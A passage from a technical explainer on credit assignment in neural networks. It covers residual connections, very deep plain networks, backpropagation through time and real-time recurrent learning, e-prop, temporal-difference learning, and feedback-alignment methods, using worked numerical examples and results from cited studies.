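A residual block outputs x + F(x), so its Jacobian is the identity plus the Jacobian of F. The identity term passes the error back unchanged. In a chain with one unit per layer, if F has a derivative of 0.1, a plain layer that computes F multiplies the error by 0.1, while a residual block multiplies it by 1.1. Over ten layers, the plain chain multiplies the error by one ten-billionth and the residual chain by about 2.6.

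Residual connections therefore prevent vanishing, but over many more blocks the same factors of 1.1 can make the gradient explode. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how residual connections affect shattering. Without normalisation, the shortcut and the block contribute equally to the gradient's variance, so each block doubles the variance. Only half of the block's contribution is common to two inputs, so the shared part of the variance grows by a factor of 1.5, and the correlation between the two inputs' gradients falls to three quarters of its previous value at every block.

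Batch normalisation slows this decay. The signal on the shortcut accumulates from block to block while each new block adds a similar amount, so block number l accounts for only about one part in l of the total. The correlation then falls by a fraction of only about 1/(2l) at that block, and over L blocks it falls roughly as 1/√L. Multiplying each block's output by a small constant such as 0.1 slows the decay further. The formulas of Balduzzi and colleagues give these values for 100 layers at the start of training:

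| Network | Variance of the gradient | Correlation between gradients for two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Residual, no normalisation | about 10³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalisation | 100 | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, blocks scaled by 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 |

Residual networks also show the effect that He and colleagues found. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports that in simplified networks, going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.54 times worse without residual connections and 1.51 times worse with them.

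### Short paths through a 110-layer network

Multiplying out the residual factors gives one term for each path the error can take. For two blocks, (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab. The 1 corresponds to skipping both blocks, a and b to passing through only one, and ab to passing through both.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, examined the paths that gradients can take through a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10. More than 95% of its 2⁵⁴ paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. They sent gradients back along single random paths and found that the gradient's size fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. To estimate how much gradient came from paths of each length, they multiplied the average size for that length by the number of such paths. Almost all of the gradient came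 from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up 0.45% of the paths.

A simple model in which each block passes on a quarter of the error gives almost the same range. The single path through all 54 blocks carries about 3 × 10⁻³³ of the error. Each path through ten blocks carries about a millionth, but there are 24 billion of them. Paths of 5 to 17 blocks account for more than 95% of the total when the sizes of all paths are added up.

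To test whether the long paths mattered, Veit and colleagues trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, which kept the paths short. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also found that deleting a single block from a trained network had no noticeable effect unless the block reduced the resolution of the image, while deleting any layer from a 15-layer plain network reduced its accuracy to chance.

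Veit and colleagues concluded that residual connections give the gradient short paths around most of the layers rather than carrying it through the network's full depth. But their estimate adds up gradient sizes and ignores cancellation between paths, and the retraining experiment doesn't show that a 23-block network would do as well, since all 54 blocks took turns in training. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) compares networks of different depths directly. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, between the 6.37% and 6.61% of two 110-layer residual networks with the same number of weights. An 8-layer version had an error of 7.37%, so some depth was still useful.

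### Ten thousand layers without residual connections

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks of up to 10,000 layers without residual connections or normalisation, relying only on a careful choice of starting weights.

The theory first identifies the right variance for the weights. If the variance is too small, the activities for different pixels become alike as the signal moves forward, and the gradients vanish on the way back. If it is too large, the activities become unrelated and the gradients explode. At the boundary between the two, the singular values of each layer's Jacobian have a mean square of 1, so the gradient keeps its size on average.

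Even if a layer roughly preserves the error's size on average, the error can grow in some directions and shrink in others. A Jacobian that multiplies half of the directions by 1.1 and the other half by 0.9 has a mean squared singular value of 1.01. If the directions lined up in 100 successive layers, the error would grow about 14,000-fold in some and shrink to about 0.00003 of its size in others. Xiao and colleagues therefore used orthogonal weights, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so all their singular values are 1. They combined these with tanh units, which are almost linear for small inputs.

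On MNIST, a 4,000-layer network with ordinary random weights of the right variance was below 60% accuracy after about 60 passes through the images. With orthogonal weights, it passed 60% after one pass and reached 95% after about seven. Networks with orthogonal weights could fit the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but they became less accurate on new images as depth increased. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to the loss of spatial detail, because each layer blended neighbouring positions. They solved the problem by setting all the starting weights to zero except those at the centre of each filter, so each position at first received input only from the same position in the layer before.

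With this change, a 10,000-layer network classified 99% of new MNIST digits and 82% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, and it needed no more passes through the data than a 1,250-layer one. The CIFAR-10 figure is low partly because the networks shrank the images early to save computation. A 50-layer version that did not do this reached 89.9%. Xiao and colleagues had shown that a plain network can learn at almost any depth, but not that more depth improves accuracy, which levelled off at tens or hundreds of layers. They suspected that residual connections and normalisation make networks better at the task as well as easier to train.

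### Several residual streams

The shortcut in an ordinary residual connection multiplies the signal by exactly 1, so it preserves the signal's size over any number of layers. Recent designs replace this fixed factor with learned ones. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, carry several parallel streams and let each layer mix them with learned weights. These weights form a matrix at each layer, and the product of many such matrices can make the signal grow or shrink, like any other product of Jacobians.

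*mHC* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that hyper-connections improve performance but can make training severely unstable for this reason. To prevent this, DeepSeek requires the entries of each mixing table to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. With two streams and a table with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), for example, activities of 4 and 2 become 3.8 and 2.2, and the total is still 6. The backward sweep uses the same table with its rows and columns exchanged, so it also preserves the total of the error signals. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), the constraint prevents uncontrolled amplification across the streams.

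The constraint preserves the total, or equivalently the mean, but not the differences between streams. In the example, the difference falls from 2 to 1.6 and would shrink by a fifth at every further layer unless the blocks renewed it. The part that the blocks add to the streams can also still explode. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model that uses four streams with this constraint but changes how strongly each block writes to them, because repeated amplification could produce extreme activities at large depths.

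Researchers are still revising the design. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proposes a different constraint on the mixing tables, on the view that the existing one limits what they can express. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) gives different streams different objectives instead of training them all on one.

### Whether the extra depth does useful work

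Great depth recently helped in reinforcement learning, where networks usually have two to five layers when their input is a short list of measurements, such as a robot's joint positions. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to 1,024 layers to control simulated robots. The robots had to reach goals without demonstrations or a designed reward. One network, the critic, learned to tell which future states belong to the same run as a given state and action. Another, the actor, learned to choose actions that the critic rated as leading to the goal.

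A simulated humanoid spent about 13 of 1,000 time steps near its goal with four-layer networks and 649 with 64-layer networks. Improvement often came in jumps: the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the goal with four layers and walked upright with 16. In a maze, it learned to vault a wall with 256 layers, and performance was still improving at 1,024. Doubling the depth from four to eight layers helped more than making the four-layer networks eight times wider.

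The gains depended on combining residual connections, layer normalisation and Swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU activation function. Removing layer normalisation or replacing Swish with the ReLU made deep networks much worse. Even with all three remedies, the actor's loss exploded at the start of training with 1,024 layers, so Wang and colleagues kept the actor at 512 layers and used 1,024 only in the critic.

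Part of the benefit of depth came from collecting better data. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, which a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow and explored poorly. Depth helped little outside this method. Standard algorithms that learn to predict future reward gained nothing beyond four layers, and when the robots learned only from a fixed set of recordings, performance fell sharply with depth in two of three tasks.

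*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports experiments that intervened in the layers of trained language models to see how they affect one another. In the second half of their layers, the models did not build on intermediate results from earlier layers, and harder inputs did not lead to deeper processing. When the researchers fitted a linear map between two models with different numbers of layers, layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

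This evidence comes from models that had already been trained, so the cause could be the architecture, the training objective or the credit that reaches each layer. An exploratory test of MoEUT, which applies the same layers repeatedly, suggested that it might use its depth more efficiently.

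## Credit over time in recurrent networks

A recurrent network also applies the same weights at every step of a sequence, such as a sentence or a sound recording. At each step, its hidden units receive any new input along with their own activity from the previous step. The output can therefore be wrong because of something a unit did a hundred steps earlier.

The small network becomes recurrent if one pair of hidden units, h1 and h2, replaces both hidden layers. At step 1 the pair receives the input of 1 and has activities of 1 and 2, as a1 and a2 did. At step 2 the units receive no new input, only their own earlier activities through the four weights that used to connect the two hidden layers, and their activities become 2 and 1. At a third step with the same four weights, h1 has an activity of 1·2 + 0.5·1 = 2.5. The weighted sum of h2 is −1·2 + 1·1 = −1, so its activity is 0. The output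 after step 3 is 2·2.5 = 5. With the target still at 1, the loss is 8.

### Backpropagation through time

Unrolling a recurrent network means drawing a separate copy of its units for every time step. The result is an ordinary deep network with one layer per step and the same weights between each pair of adjacent layers. Backpropagation through time (BPTT) runs the usual backward pass through this unrolled network.

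| Step | Activities of h1 and h2 | Error signals of h1 and h2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 8 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 8, 4 |
| 3 | 2.5, 0 | 8, −4 |

The weight from h2 to h1, which is 0.5, acts twice, so its gradient is the sum of two products. The product is 8·1 = 8 between steps 2 and 3 and 8·2 = 16 between steps 1 and 2, for a total of 24. As a check, raising this weight to 0.501 raises the output to 5.006 and the loss by about 0.024.

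The backward sweep needs the activities from every step, so n units running for T steps require n·T stored numbers, or 16 million for 1,000 units and 16,000 steps. In *Backpropagation Through Time*, Werbos (1990) defined true real-time learning as a single pass through the data with no memory of earlier times, and pointed out that ordinary backpropagation can work this way but BPTT cannot. Engineers often save memory by running BPTT separately on shorter windows of the sequence, but this discards all credit for events before each window. Reusing the same weights also worsens the shrinking and growth of error signals described in the previous section, because the same directions tend to shrink or grow at every step.

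### Carrying the influence forward

Real-time recurrent learning (RTRL), which Williams and Zipser (1989) presented in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoids the backward sweep. It keeps a table of the rates at which every unit's current activity changes with every weight, and updates it at each step:

influence now = (Jacobian of this step) · (influence before) + immediate effect

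The weight from h2 to h1 has no influence on either unit at step 1, because it has not acted yet. At step 2 its influence on h1 is 2, the activity of h2 at step 1. At step 3 its influence on h1 is 1·2 + 1 = 3, where 1·2 carries over from step 2 and 1 is the immediate effect. Its influence on h2 stays at zero. The derivative of the output with respect to the weight is therefore 2·3 = 6, and the derivative of the loss is 4·6 = 24, which matches the gradient from BPTT.

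RTRL's table of derivatives has an entry for each pair of unit and weight. A network of n units has about n² recurrent weights, so the table has about n³ entries, and multiplying it by the Jacobian takes about n⁴ multiplications per step. With 1,000 units, the table holds a billion numbers and updating it takes a trillion multiplications per step, compared with a million to run the network. BPTT stores less than RTRL unless the sequence is longer than n² steps, or a million steps for this network. RTRL's gradient is also exact only while the weights stay fixed, because the table otherwise includes effects calculated with earlier weights.

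Marschall, Cho and Savin (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Online Learning Algorithms for Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, linked this difference to the one between reverse-mode and forward-mode differentiation, since BPTT starts from a single loss and RTRL starts from every weight. A practical rule that learns while the network runs must therefore either compress the influence table or predict future error signals.

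Some networks need only a small table, even without approximation. If each unit feeds back only to itself, a weight affects just one unit in its layer, and the table needs only about n² entries. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) explains that this saving holds only for a single recurrent layer, since a weight in a lower layer also affects every layer above it. According to *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (2026), a simple version of RTRL for L recurrent layers needs L(L + 1)/2 tables, which is 55 for ten layers.

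The most drastic compression drops the carried-forward part and keeps only the immediate effect. In the example, this gives a gradient of 8 instead of 24. *Immediate Derivatives Suffice for Online Recurrent Adaptation* (Shalev-Merin, 2026) found that this method still matched full RTRL to within three percentage points when a network had to adapt to drifting brain recordings, and did as well as RTRL on small artificial tasks. Tasks like these probably depend little on distant events. Marschall and colleagues found, on two artificial tasks, that the alignment between a rule's gradient and the exact gradient did not predict how well the rule learned.

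### The LSTM's memory cell

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, changes the network instead of the learning rule. Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997, building on Hochreiter's idea of a unit that passes the error back unchanged. Each memory cell holds a number and updates it at every step:

cell now = f · (cell before) + i · (new content)

The forget gate f and the input gate i are units with activities between 0 and 1, and training adjusts their incoming weights like any others. When f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its content, and the error signal passes back through that step multiplied by 1. In the 1997 design this factor was always 1. Forget gates came later and let a cell clear its content.

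An LSTM cell with a forget gate of 0.99 passes back 37% of the error signal over 100 steps. A logistic unit with a self-connection of weight 1 passes back at most a quarter at each step, which leaves less than 10⁻⁶⁰ of the signal after 100 steps. The LSTM cell preserves the signal only while its gate stays near 1, since a gate of 0.5 would pass back about 10⁻³⁰ over 100 steps. Error that leaves the cell through the gates or other units is still multiplied by ordinary Jacobians.

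### Attention as a short route

Attention gives a distant input a direct connection to the output. The network keeps the activities from all earlier steps and adds them up, weighting each by a number that depends on how well that step matches the current one. These attention weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose three earlier steps have activities of 1, 3 and 2 and attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The sum is 1.5. If it should have been 2.5, its error signal is −1, and the three activities receive error signals of −0.7, −0.2 and −0.1. With the same weights, these error signals would be the same whether the activities came from three or three thousand steps ago.

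Credit also reaches the matching scores that the network converts into attention weights, usually with softmax. With softmax, raising the second step's score raises the sum at a rate of 0.2·(3 − 1.5) = 0.3, so gradient descent will give that step more weight. But a step with almost no attention weight gets almost no credit, even if it contains information needed for the output.

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, use attention instead of recurrence. The length of an error's path back to an early word therefore depends on the number of layers, not on the distance between words. But the network must store the activities of the whole sequence and compare each step with all earlier ones, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 steps.

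### E-prop: a trace and a learning signal

BPTT's need to store the whole past makes it an unlikely model of learning in the brain. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, proposed eligibility propagation, or e-prop, which compresses the influence table to about one entry per connection. It splits the gradient into two factors:

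gradient = sum over all steps of (learning signal of the receiving unit) · (eligibility trace of the connection)

The eligibility trace records how the weight has affected the receiving unit's own state, and the connection can update it as the network runs. The learning signal is the effect of the unit's activity on the loss. The formula is exact if the learning signal includes every later effect, but some of those effects have not happened yet. E-prop therefore uses only the unit's direct effect on the output, multiplied by the current output error.

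Werbos illustrated the difference between direct and total effects with two equations, z2 = 4·z1 and z3 = 3·z1 + 5·z2. The direct effect of z1 on z3 is 3, but the total effect is 3 + 5·4 = 23 because z1 also affects z3 through z2.

In the small recurrent network, we can treat each unit's weight of 1 onto itself as its own memory. For the weight from h2 to h1, the trace is 3 at the last step and the learning signal is 4·2 = 8, so e-prop gives the exact gradient of 24. For the weight from h1 to h2, e-prop gives zero, because h2 is off at step 3 and its trace has vanished. The true gradient is 4, because h2 affected h1 at step 2 and h1 then affected the output. E-prop misses this because it leaves out all routes through other units.

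Bellec and colleagues applied the rule to spiking neurons, which add up incoming pulses in a voltage that leaks away and send out a pulse, or spike, when the voltage crosses a threshold. Because a spike is all or nothing, they replaced its real slope with a made-up smooth one. Some neurons also adapted, meaning that each spike raised the neuron's threshold, which then fell back slowly. A trace that includes this slow change can last more than a second.

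Bellec and colleagues tested e-prop on a simulated version of a rodent experiment. Cues appeared on the left and right during the first 1,050 milliseconds of a trial, and the network later had to choose the side with more cues. The learning signal was zero until the last 150 milliseconds of the 2,250-millisecond trial. E-prop learned the task a little more slowly than BPTT, and even BPTT failed without adapting neurons. When extra layers separated the recurrent neurons from the output, BPTT still learned the task but e-prop did not, because the credit then had to pass through other neurons.

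### A memory that e-prop cannot write

The omission also matters when a network holds memory in its connections. *Local credit assignment through short-term synaptic states in spiking networks* (Diaz and Hesse, 2026) studies networks in which each spike briefly strengthens the neuron's outgoing synapses, an effect that fades over about a second. A neuron can store a cue in these synapses without continuing to fire. For the neuron to learn to do this, its incoming weights need credit for the spikes they caused, the state those spikes left in the outgoing synapses, and that state's later effect on other neurons.

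In their delayed association task, the network received one of two cues for 50 milliseconds, waited 800 milliseconds and then received a burst of input that was the same for both cues. Its output had to identify the cue. In one version, the starting weights made every neuron respond identically to both cues, so the network had to learn to store which cue it had received. Diaz and Hesse added a second trace to e-prop. This trace records how each incoming weight has changed the state of the neuron's outgoing synapses. The table gives the fraction of new trials that networks of 100 neurons got right, where chance is 0.5.

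| Task | E-prop | E-prop with the added trace | BPTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed association, no initial preference | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Delayed association, random starting weights | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Delayed XOR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Counting cues on two sides | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

With random starting weights, some neurons happened to prefer one cue, and e-prop could learn to read that difference but could not create one. Two controls support this explanation. BPTT also stayed at chance when Diaz and Hesse removed the route through the synaptic state from its gradient. Giving e-prop the extra feedback without the extra trace left it at 0.51.

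E-prop can learn across a delay in some networks. With adapting neurons and synapses of constant strength, it scored 0.95 or more on delayed association, because each neuron's own state held the memory. The networks had at most 200 neurons, the delays were fixed, and every task had a yes-or-no answer. In a brain, information about a neuron's outgoing synapses would also have to reach its incoming ones, and Diaz and Hesse knew of no direct evidence that lasting changes in synapses use such a signal.

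### Predicting the error

In *Backpropagation through space, time and the brain* (2024; published in Nature Communications in 2026), Ellenberger, Haider and colleagues predicted error signals before they arrive. They did this because a neuron responds late to its input, as its voltage takes time to build up. Its current activity affects the output a little later, so the error that should train its synapses is a future one.

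In their model, separate error neurons carry error signals back through the layers and shift them forward in time by as much as the forward neurons delay the activity. They do this by extrapolating from the current error and its rate of change:

predicted error = error + τ · (rate of change of the error)

Here τ is the time the neuron's voltage takes to respond. If the error is 3 and rising by 0.1 per millisecond, and τ is 10 milliseconds, the prediction is 4. Real neurons can do something similar, since their firing often depends on both the size of their input and how fast it is rising.

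For a steadily oscillating error, the prediction has the same timing as the exact error signal from BPTT, but it is too large. If the neuron's own output does not look ahead, the prediction is too large by a factor of 1 + (ωτ)², where ω is the angular frequency of the oscillation. With τ at 10 milliseconds, the prediction is 9% too large for an error that repeats every 210 milliseconds, and ten times its correct size for one that repeats every 21 milliseconds.

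Ellenberger and colleagues tested the model on short noisy sequences, with the signal in only a quarter of each, and on one-second recordings of spoken commands. Their networks updated the weights as each sequence arrived, while the comparison networks processed whole sequences before updating. The comparison networks included a network of gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, on both tasks. On the spoken commands they also included an LSTM, which scored 94.0%.

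| Task | Ellenberger and colleagues | GRU | Non-recurrent network that sees the whole sequence at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sequences | 93.5% | 94.0% | 65.5% |
| Spoken commands | 91.4% | 94.9% | 88.0% |

The noisy sequences required at least four layers, because each layer of slow neurons lengthens the network's memory. In predicting a chaotic series, the average error was 14.25%, compared with 13.37% for an LSTM in earlier work. In all these networks, the hidden neurons sent output only to the next layer, so each neuron's memory came from its own delay. Ellenberger and colleagues expected the method to extend to connections within a layer but left proving and testing this for later. According to EBRAINS's *From brains to AI*, they are now looking for signs of the mechanism in brain data.

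### One late reward and many actions

Reinforcement learning has a different problem with time. In a recurrent network, every step from an early activity to the output is a known calculation, so BPTT can compute exactly how that activity affects the output. A chess program can't compute how the result of a game depends on its twelfth move in this way, because the opponent's replies come in between and have no known slopes. The program also can't tell from the result which other move would have been better. Even a program with no memory has this problem, and a recurrent network that learns to transcribe speech from labelled recordings doesn't.

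Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, learns to predict the reward still to come from each situation. This prediction is the situation's value, V. After each action, the learner compares its old prediction with a slightly better informed one:

temporal-difference error = reward + γ · V(next situation) − V(current situation)

The constant γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner moves V for the current situation a fraction of the way towards the new estimate. It also makes the action it took more likely if the error was positive.

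Suppose an agent always passes through situations A, B and C and then receives a reward of 1. All values start at 0, γ is 1 and each update corrects half of the error.

| After run | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Credit moves back one situation per run. Once B has a value, an action that leads from A to B earns credit before the reward arrives. To move credit back faster, the learner can keep a fading record of recent situations and use each error to correct the values of all of them.

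Both problems arise at once when a recurrent network learns from rewards. Bellec and colleagues combined the two solutions by multiplying the temporal-difference error, broadcast to all neurons, by a fading record of each connection's learning signal and trace. A single network trained this way, given one video frame at a time, learned to play the Atari games Pong and Fishing Derby. On Fishing Derby, where memory helps, it matched the scores of LSTM networks trained offline.

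## Sending errors back without copying the forward weights

Backpropagation sends the error back through the forward weights, which a computer can read from memory. A synapse passes signals in only one direction, so in a brain the error would have to return through other synapses with the same strengths as the forward ones.

Copying the forward weights would require moving information about each weight from one synapse to another, which Stephen Grossberg called the weight transport problem in 1987. Two years later Francis Crick observed that backpropagation, taken literally, needs information to travel quickly back along a neuron's axon, the fibre that carries its output, from every synapse the axon makes. Neurons do carry material back along their axons, but this transport is orders of magnitude slower than neural activity, as Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues noted in *Random synaptic feedback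 weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016). Weight transport is one of several objections to backpropagation as a model of the brain, and it is also a practical problem for neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses.

### Fixed random feedback weights

Earlier proposals added separate feedback connections and some way of keeping their weights equal to the forward weights. Lillicrap and colleagues instead gave the feedback connections fixed random weights, a method they called feedback alignment.

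In the small network, suppose the random feedback weights from the output to b1 and b2 are both 1, where backpropagation would use the forward weights of 2 and −1. The error signals are then 2 and 2 instead of 4 and −2, so b2's has the wrong sign. The alignment angle between the two pairs of signals is about 72 degrees. Updating only the four weights into b1 and b2, with a learning rate of 0.01, lowers the output from 3 to 2.9 and the loss from 2 to 1.805. The correct error signals would have lowered the loss to 1.125, so the random feedback helps, but much less.

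The feedback weights help here because the error signal they send back is less than 90 degrees from the one backpropagation would send. With one output, this means that the products of each forward weight and its feedback weight add up to a positive number. For forward weights of 2 and −1 and feedback weights of 1 and 1, the sum is 2·1 + (−1)·1 = 1. Feedback weights of −1 and −1 would give −1, and the resulting step would raise the loss.

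Lillicrap and colleagues trained a network of linear units with random feedback weights and measured the angle between the resulting hidden-unit updates and those of backpropagation. The angle started near 90 degrees because the feedback weights were unrelated to the forward weights. An angle that stayed there would allow little learning, but it shrank during training, though never to zero, and the loss fell as fast as with backpropagation. Training only the output weights hardly reduced the loss, and sending the same reward to every unit reduced it slowly.

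On MNIST, feedback alignment misclassified 2.1% of new digits, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. Its error rate rose only to 2.4% with half of the forward weights and half of the feedback weights removed at random, which left a quarter of the pairs of units connected in both directions. In another task, a network with two hidden layers did better than one with a single hidden layer, and a control with the first layer frozen confirmed that learning in the early weights helped.

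### Why the forward weights align

The feedback weights stay fixed, so the forward weights must move towards them. In the step above, b1 and b2 each fell by 0.1 because both feedback weights are 1. Now suppose only the output weights learn. The output's error signal is 1.9, so the delta rule changes each output weight by −0.01 · 1.9 times the activity it receives. Each of those activities is 0.1 lower than before, so each output weight ends up 0.0019 higher than it would have with the old activities. The hidden layer's update has therefore added equal amounts to the output weights, matching the 1:1 ratio of the feedback weights.

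The error enters the updates to both the hidden and output weights, so its sign cancels unless it changes between the two updates. If the output had been too low, both activities would have risen, and the delta rule would have raised the output weights in proportion to them.

In this example the effect is small compared with the rest of the update, which comes from the starting activities of 2 and 1 and doesn't depend on the feedback weights. Learned activity matters more when the network starts with small weights. If a linear network has one output and all its forward weights start at zero, the output weights stay an exact positive multiple of the feedback weights as long as the steps are small. Lillicrap and colleagues showed the process by training a network in three phases, first the hidden weights, then the output weights, and then the hidden weights again. The hidden layer learned effectively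 only in the last phase.

### Sending the output error straight to every layer

Feedback alignment still passes the error back one layer at a time. Direct feedback alignment, which Arild Nøkland proposed in 2016, sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through that layer's own fixed random weights. In the small network, feedback weights of 1 from the output to a1 and a2 would give them error signals of 2 and 2. The vector (2, 2) is 45 degrees from backpropagation's (6, 0).

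All the hidden layers can then compute their updates at once. This removes backwards locking, though each layer still has to wait for the forward pass to reach the output. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, estimated that full parallelism would cut the backward time for a 32-layer residual network from 3.45 to 0.24 milliseconds per step.

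### Harder images

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, tested variants of feedback alignment and of target propagation, which gives each layer a target state. Many did well on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they were significantly worse than backpropagation. The gap was largest in locally connected networks, which are like convolutional networks but learn separate weights at every position. Learning separate weights makes them more like the brain, which has no evident way to copy one set of weights across the visual field.

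According to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*, feedback alignment was already known to get worse as networks get deeper, and normalising each layer's output had brought random feedback close to backpropagation in some architectures.

A rule called sign-symmetry uses feedback weights that have the same signs as the forward weights but not the same sizes. In the small network, feedback weights of 1 and −1 give error signals of 2 and −2, only 18 degrees from the correct ones. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) reported that sign-symmetry came close to backpropagation on ImageNet and beat feedback alignment by a wide margin.

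Bartunov and colleagues had not tested sign-symmetry. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* also notes that locally connected networks have to be small because they store so many separate weights, and that its own feedback alignment runs used backpropagation in the last layer. Sign-symmetry reduces weight transport but does not eliminate it, since each forward weight's sign still has to reach the corresponding feedback connection.

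### Signs that come from the wiring

If a network's wiring fixes the signs of its weights, errors can be sent back without copying those signs. *Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in networks that obey Dale's principle, the observation that a neuron's outgoing synapses are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. Each layer has a positive and a negative stream of units. Units excite the next layer's units in their own stream and inhibit those in the other, and every learned weight is zero or more.

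More activity in a positive unit increases activity in later positive units and decreases it in later negative units, which then inhibit the positive ones less. More activity in a positive unit therefore raises a positive output along every route, while more activity in a negative unit lowers it. Only the sizes of these effects depend on the weights.

The error diffusion learning rule does not estimate the sizes of the forward weights. Each hidden unit receives the error of a single output, determined by the unit's position in the layer. With ten classes, units 3, 13, 23 and so on receive the error for class 3, and the negative stream receives it with the sign reversed. The rule needs no random feedback weights.

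Error diffusion reached 96.7% accuracy on MNIST and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.6% and 69.1% for direct feedback alignment in a network with weights of either sign. The error diffusion network had about four times as many weights. Each image belongs to one class and not to the other nine, so the raw errors mostly push outputs down. Subtracting each class's average error over the batch offsets this. Without the subtraction, accuracy fell to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 but dropped only 0.3 points on MNIST. Replacing the network's unusually wide logistic functions with standard ones cut MNIST accuracy to 25.3%.

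Yamada and colleagues also trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning. On the HalfCheetah running task, error diffusion scored 5,494, while backpropagation scored 3,520 and direct feedback alignment scored 5,581. In Craftax, an open-ended exploration game, error diffusion scored 20.9 and backpropagation scored 27.0.

### What an alignment angle leaves out

Researchers usually support a feedback rule by reporting its accuracy and its average alignment with the true gradient. In *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026) found that both can look reasonable even when the hidden layers have learned nothing useful. They trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and added a control in which the residual blocks kept their random starting weights.

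| Training of the residual blocks | Accuracy | Angle implied by the average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 60.7% | about 0° |
| Feedback alignment | 34.5% | 61° |
| Direct feedback alignment | 29.7% | 79° |
| None (random blocks) | 34.9% | – |

Both angles were below 90 degrees, yet the trained blocks were no better than random ones. The difference was much larger in a small vision transformer, where random blocks gave 57.0%, compared with 16.3% for feedback alignment and 25.6% for direct feedback alignment.

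Part of the trouble was that averaging the cosine across blocks hid that some blocks were getting almost no useful credit. In a network with four blocks, feedback alignment averaged 0.23, but its cosine was 0.95 at the deepest block and 0.01 at the shallowest. Direct feedback alignment averaged 0.10, with a cosine of 0.39 at the shallowest block and about zero at the deepest.

The measurement of the angle to the true gradient also broke down. These rules reward a block for producing output in the direction of its teaching signal, with no penalty on size. Under direct feedback alignment, the activity entering the final normalisation grew from about 100 to about 100 million. Normalisation divides by that size, so the true gradient shrank until the software was measuring the angle to rounding noise.

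Hao and colleagues then penalised large outputs, which made the angles valid again, but they still didn't predict which rule trained the blocks best. A rule with a cosine of 0.68 in the deep layers reached 36.0% accuracy, while one with a cosine of 0.32 reached 45.3%. An angle below 90 degrees guarantees only that a small enough step lowers the loss, not that thousands of larger steps will build useful features. Hao and colleagues recommend reporting the angle for each layer and checking that the trained network beats one with random blocks by at least two percentage points. Their networks were small and classified only CIFAR images, so the thresholds may not carry over to other models.

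### Feedback that changes with the input

A fixed feedback matrix sends the same signal for a given output error, even though the correct signal depends on which hidden units are on. For an output error of 2 in the small network, a1 and a2 should receive 6 and 0 when b2 is on, but 4 and 2 when b2 is off.

Lin and colleagues therefore replaced each feedback matrix with a small two-layer network, a method they called nonlinear direct feedback alignment. Each of these surrogate networks learns to predict the correct label from the activity of one hidden layer in the main network. That layer's error signal is the main network's output error multiplied by the surrogate's Jacobian at the current activity. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images classified correctly.

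| Network | Backpropagation | Direct feedback alignment | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 69.22 | 44.20 | 61.28 |
| ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer | 73.58 | 0.72 | 66.27 |

Feedback worked best when it was both nonlinear and learned. With ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, plain direct feedback alignment reached 27.2% accuracy. Learning a linear feedback matrix raised this to 36.4%, a fixed nonlinear surrogate gave 40.1%, and a learned nonlinear one gave 55.4%, still well below backpropagation's 68.0%.

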